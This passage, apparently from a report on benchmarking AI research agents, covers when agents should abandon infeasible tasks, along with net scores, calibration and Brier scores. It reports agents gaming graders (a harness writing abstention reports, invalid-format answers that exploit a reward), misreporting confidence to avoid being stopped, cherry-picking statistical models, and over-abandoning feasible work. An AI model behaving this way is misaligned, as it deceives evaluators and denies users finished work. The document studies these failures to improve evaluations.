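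An agent must also be able to submit "no solution found" as a complete answer. If it has to produce a model or a paper, as the TabPFN agent did, nobody can tell whether it persisted by choice. The option should be available on every task and require evidence, such as the experiments behind the conclusion and the smallest effect they could have detected. In AgentAbstain, agents must either explicitly decline or ask for clarification. In 17.8% of the runs on twins, they avoided the wrong action without saying so, which would leave a user unsure whether the work was finished.

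Infeasible tasks may also differ from solvable ones in ways unrelated to the obstacle, such as shorter descriptions, tidier data or newer file dates. In the sensor example, the two versions should have the same file names, the same share of breakdowns and the same baseline score. Designers can check for such cues by showing a model only the task's text and a list of its files, and asking whether the task is infeasible. If half the tasks are planted nulls, accuracy well above 50% means that the text or file list reveals which ones they are. The check is harder to interpret for real failed projects, because the model may be recognising a bad idea, which is a legitimate skill.

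People who provide a human baseline should get the same mix of tasks, instructions and time as the agent. If they know that their tasks are solvable and the agent doesn't, the comparison favors them on solvable tasks and doesn't test their judgement about unsolvable ones. Designers should keep abandoned attempts in the data, along with the time spent on them. The human results also show whether people can recognize the dead ends. If experts can't tell an unsolvable twin from its solvable version within the budget, an agent that keeps working on the twin hasn't made an obvious mistake.

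### Failed ideas that may work later

An idea that fails today may succeed later with better hardware, more data or a new trick, so calling a real project infeasible may be wrong. Designers can largely avoid this problem by making a narrower claim, such as "Three teams did not reach 85% with this method in 500 GPU-hours each", which remains true even if somebody later succeeds with 50,000. Later success also doesn't show that stopping was a mistake, since even the best policy in the stopping model abandons some feasible projects.

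If an agent solves a task labeled impossible within the original limits, the label was wrong. The grader should therefore run on every submission, including those for tasks the designers believe are impossible, and a solved task should move to the solvable group. Planted nulls mostly avoid this problem because even better methods will never predict a coin flip. A pass on the sensor twin would therefore point to leaked labels or a mistake in the design.

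### The cost of validation

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* warns that validating ideas at scale takes a lot of computing power, often more than academic laboratories have. This is a serious objection to using real failed projects. If three teams each spend 500 GPU-hours on an idea, the designers have used 1,500 GPU-hours to certify one dead end, and they still can't be sure of it. A planted null needs no such search because its construction guarantees the dead end. A matched pair takes an intermediate amount of work, since designers can reuse the calibration of the solvable task but have to search for substitutes.

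Running the agents is also expensive, because an agent that never stops will use its whole budget on every infeasible task. An infeasible twin of a task with eight GPUs and a 48-hour limit could add 384 GPU-hours to each evaluation. Few designers could afford many twins, and small sets give imprecise results. If an agent gets half of 20 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

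The best compromise is probably hundreds of small planted nulls and a few real projects. The nulls, each needing only minutes on one GPU, would measure how often an agent stops correctly, and the real projects would give some indication of whether that skill carries over to research. Laboratories already pay for failed projects, so the extra expense is mostly in keeping good records. Those records have to begin when the project does, because a goal and budget written down after a failure may reflect what the team learned from it.

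## How to score the decision to stop

When a benchmark includes impossible tasks, the share of tasks solved is an inadequate score, because an agent can never raise it by stopping. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a similar incentive in existing agent benchmarks, where guessing a missing detail usually scores at least as well as pausing to ask. In one benchmark's database tasks, the grader checks only the table's final state, so an agent that guesses the right record gets the same credit as one that looked it up.

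Rewarding only correct stops creates the opposite problem. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) left an agent's model (GPT-5.5) unchanged and used an automated search to improve its harness, the prompts and software around the model. When the search selected only for correct abstention on blocked tasks, the agent handled 25% of unseen blocked retail tasks correctly, the same as before, but the share of feasible retail tasks it solved fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. When the search also rewarded solving feasible tasks, the agent still solved 59.4% of them. These figures are rough because they come from one run per task. On command-line tasks, which the team ran three times, the agent wrongly gave up on 4.4% of feasible tasks with the abstention-only harness and 0.7% with the other.

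### Four outcomes and a net score

A score for stopping has to account for four outcomes:

| | Agent continues | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible task | Solved | Premature abandonment |
| Infeasible task | Futile continuation | Justified stop |

The table simplifies the decision. An agent can continue on a feasible task and still run out of time, which may be an ordinary failure. A stop that looks premature may also have been right given the evidence, as in the stopping model. The labels are therefore more useful for calculating rates over many tasks than for judging single runs.

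A net score avoids having to label each stop:

$$\text{net score} = Vs - ct - Ff$$

Here s is 1 if the agent delivers a valid solution and 0 otherwise, t is the effort it uses, and f is 1 if it claims a success that the grader rejects. V is the value of a solution, c the cost of a unit of effort and F the penalty for a false claim. With the stopping model's values of 100 for a solution and 2 for a day's work, and a penalty of 50, the scores are:

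| Outcome | Net score |
|---|---|
| Solved after 10 days | 80 |
| Stopped after 5 days, whether or not the task was feasible | −10 |
| Failed after 60 days and admitted it | −120 |
| Failed after 60 days and claimed success | −170 |

A justified stop and a premature one get the same score, but an agent that abandons a feasible task misses the chance to score 80. Over many tasks, it will average less than an agent that stops only when it should. An agent that quits every task immediately scores 0, so a positive average means the agent was worth running.

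### The break-even share

Which agent looks better can depend on how many tasks should end in a stop. On DMAIC-Bench, where a failed check rules out further analysis, GPT-6 Astra was right in 82% of cases where it should continue and 23% of cases where it should stop. Permission to stop changed these figures to 67% and 79%. If a share q of cases calls for stopping, its overall accuracy is

$$\text{without permission: } 0.82(1-q) + 0.23q$$

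$$\text{with permission: } 0.67(1-q) + 0.79q$$

Permission to stop lowers accuracy by 15 points on tasks where the agent should continue and raises it by 56 points on tasks where it should stop. If q is the share of tasks where the agent should stop, overall accuracy is the same with and without permission when q = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.56), or about 21%.

| Share that should stop | Accuracy without permission | Accuracy with permission |
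|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 68% |
| 17% | 72% | 69% |
| 21% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 53% | 73% |

The benchmark's own share is 17% (52 of 300 decisions), so by this measure permission to stop made Astra slightly worse. Yet the average reward Peng and colleagues calculated for Astra rose from 0.662 to 0.717. Their reward also depends on how many of the agent's analyses the task required, and an agent that stops runs fewer unnecessary analyses.

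The break-even share could be anywhere from about 6% to 40%, based on combining the extremes of the 95% intervals for the gain (42 to 72 points) and the loss (5 to 28 points). In the replication on 32 paired tasks, it was about 18%.

The calculation also treats the two errors as equally harmful. If continuing wrongly does three times as much harm as stopping wrongly, the break-even share falls to about 8%. If it does a third as much harm, the share rises to about 45%.

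### Choosing the penalties

Designers can base c on the market price of computing and model use, but V and F require judgement. At the end of a run, when the effort is already spent, claiming a success that has probability p of being valid earns pV − (1 − p)F on average. The claim is worth making only if

$$p > \frac{F}{V+F}$$

With V = 100 and F = 50, the agent should claim success when it is more than 33% sure. To raise that threshold to 90%, F would have to be 900. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common training reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. A large penalty discourages bluffing, but it also discourages agents from submitting good solutions they can't fully check.

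Models may not respond to a stated penalty in this way. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question.

A prompt's wording can affect abstention much more than the confidence threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models and found that adding a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Both studies used short questions, so results may differ on long research tasks. Designers can test this by running the same tasks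 with several penalties and checking whether agents stop at different times.

### Probability reports

Evaluators can track how an agent's beliefs change by asking it at intervals, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its budget, to estimate its chance of success within the remaining budget. They can learn more this way than from the final decision to stop alone. If the agent reports a probability r and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the squared error is (r − y)². The average over many reports is the Brier score, and lower is better.

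Suppose the true chance is 30%. An agent that reports 30% has an average error of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while one that reports 80% has an average error of 0.46. In general, when the true chance is p, the expected error is

$$p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

This is smallest when r = p, so the agent does best by reporting what it believes.

An agent is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. But a calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its successes from its failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that reports 70% confidence in all its work with one that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and the second scores about 0.03.

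Older models' confidence estimates were poor guides to when to stop. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a separate copy of each model assessed its work on 100 software tasks. After seeing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of the attempts had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell as its runs went on, by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A rule that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would have ended many runs that went on to succeed.

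A warning that a task is impossible can save tokens even when it comes late. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs and asked models after each turn to estimate the budget they still needed or declare the task impossible. In failed runs, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping at the first "impossible" would still have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering success rates by only 1.6–4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens but also raised the most false alarms, so whether its warnings were better than those of a model with fewer false alarms depends on V and c.

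Training can improve a model's confidence reports. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the run's final outcome. This training reduced a standard measure of calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering task success. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara also warns that reports can look informative only because long runs fail more often, so evaluators should compare reports made at the same stage.

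### Why good forecasts don't ensure good stopping

The decision to stop depends on how much time and money further work would take, as well as its chance of success. A 5% chance may justify another hour but not another month. An agent also has to act on its forecast, and many don't. The two retail harnesses that Chen and colleagues selected had nearly equal Brier scores (0.227 and 0.233), even though one solved twice as many feasible tasks as the other. In an earlier command-line test, the agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of blocked tasks but responded fully correctly in only 40.6%.

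Wang and colleagues also applied the correct threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence met it. On one very hard set of questions with high penalties, this improved the average score of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information they hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. But none did better than abstaining on every question, because they were still too confident.

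An agent can also stop well with poor calibration. If it reports 80% when its chance of success is 40%, and 50% when its chance is 10%, a rule that stops it when it reports less than 60% may work well. Evaluators should therefore report the Brier score alongside the net score.

Forecasts become less reliable when they determine whether the agent may continue. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this conflict. Suppose a program ends a run when the agent reports a chance of success below 20%, and the agent wants to continue but believes its chance is 15%. Reporting 20% raises its expected squared error by only 0.0025, a small penalty for staying in the run. Evaluators can measure honest beliefs by questioning a copy of the run instead, as in the experiment with the failed search tool.

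### Scoring a negative result

If the agent stops and reports that a method doesn't work, the grader should check whether the claim is true, whether the tests could have detected an effect, and whether the claim goes beyond what the tests showed.

An agent's conclusion is easiest to check on a planted null, a task built to contain no effect. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes agents that gave a strong "yes" on data meant to contain no effect. Some misread high p-values as strong evidence, while others tried several statistical models and relied on the most significant result. But a correct answer of "no effect" may be a lucky guess. If half the tasks are planted nulls, an agent that always reports no effect will be right half the time without running an experiment.

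The report should therefore state the smallest effect its tests would probably have detected. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does this for its own benchmark, where 268 items give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.037 between two models' accuracy scores. A null result there would be weak evidence against a difference of 0.01. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist for AI evaluations that includes how evaluators handled optional stopping. Evaluators can bias a result if they stop collecting data when the result looks favorable. This checklist item also applies to an agent that decides when to end its own experiments.

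One of GPT-6 Astra's DMAIC-Bench reports is a good model for scope. In the task, factory inspectors accepted or rejected circuit boards by eye. Two studies showed that their judgements were unreliable, even after the factory rewrote its criteria. When given permission to stop, Astra ended the analysis there, listed the calculations it had not done, and said that the data could not establish whether the production line met its 2% limit on rejected boards. Under the original instructions, it reached the same view of the inspectors but still calculated the reject rate and other results.

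All three checks should be conditions for credit, because a true claim without adequate tests is a guess. The amount of credit also matters. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, gives at most 83.3 points out of 100 for a justified decision not to propose a hypothesis. If a benchmark gave 83.3 points for any stop on an infeasible task, and half its tasks were infeasible, an agent could average almost 42 points by quitting every task immediately.

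### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a measure of how well agents turn money into progress on optimisation problems. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than humans on small budgets and then level off, so an agent with a higher horizon is probably stronger.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It estimated that each 1% reduction in training time takes about $2,500 of human labor. Six models then tried to improve on an existing record, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 had an expenditure horizon of about $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 about $3,300. These figures depend heavily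 on the estimated labor cost. If a 1% improvement took $10,000 of labor, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if it took $1,000, the horizon would be $120.

The measure counts the cost of failed experiments and shows where further spending brings little return, which a single final score would hide. However, we can learn almost nothing from it about infeasible projects. METR chose the speedrun partly because progress had been regular, with 82 records in two years. On an infeasible project, neither people nor agents would improve anything, so both curves would stay flat and no crossing point could distinguish them. The harness also prompted agents to continue to a large token limit, because they often declared themselves finished too early. Contributors to the speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but the project as a whole kept producing improvements.

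Like other human baselines on solvable tasks, the measure therefore doesn't test how well an agent decides when to abandon an infeasible project. Evaluators could correct this by comparing total value with total spending across a mix of feasible and infeasible projects.

### Gaming and separate results

Agents and their developers can exploit any reward for stopping. When Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone to train a small model to estimate budgets, it either called every task impossible or exploited the reward by giving answers in an invalid format. Chen and colleagues built a harness that wrote the abstention report itself. A simple grader would have credited it with 53 of 64 blocked tasks, although the agent had written none of the reports. Their main score therefore requires the agent to write the report and identify the right obstacle.

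Rules about what counts as a stop can also change the rankings. AgentAbstain (Liu et al.) counts it as a failure when a model avoids a wrong action without saying so. Giving full credit instead would add 24 points to Kimi K2.5's score for handling both tasks in a pair. Half credit would leave the ranking of the 17 models almost unchanged.

Evaluators should report results separately for feasible and infeasible tasks. For feasible tasks, they should give the shares solved and abandoned and the average resources used. For infeasible tasks, they should give the share that ended in a justified stop, the average resources used before stopping, and the rate of false claims. Readers can then calculate an overall score for the mix of projects they expect.

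A combined average can rank an agent below another that does worse in every category. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 wasted a smaller share of its spending than Claude Opus 5.5 on both payments (2.7% against 3.6%) and research (39.2% against 48.8%). But when the benchmark pooled all spending, Opus wasted less (20.2% against 24.4%), because Fable spent a larger share of its money on research, where both agents wasted far more. Infeasible tasks could distort an average in the same way if agents spend different shares of their budgets on them.
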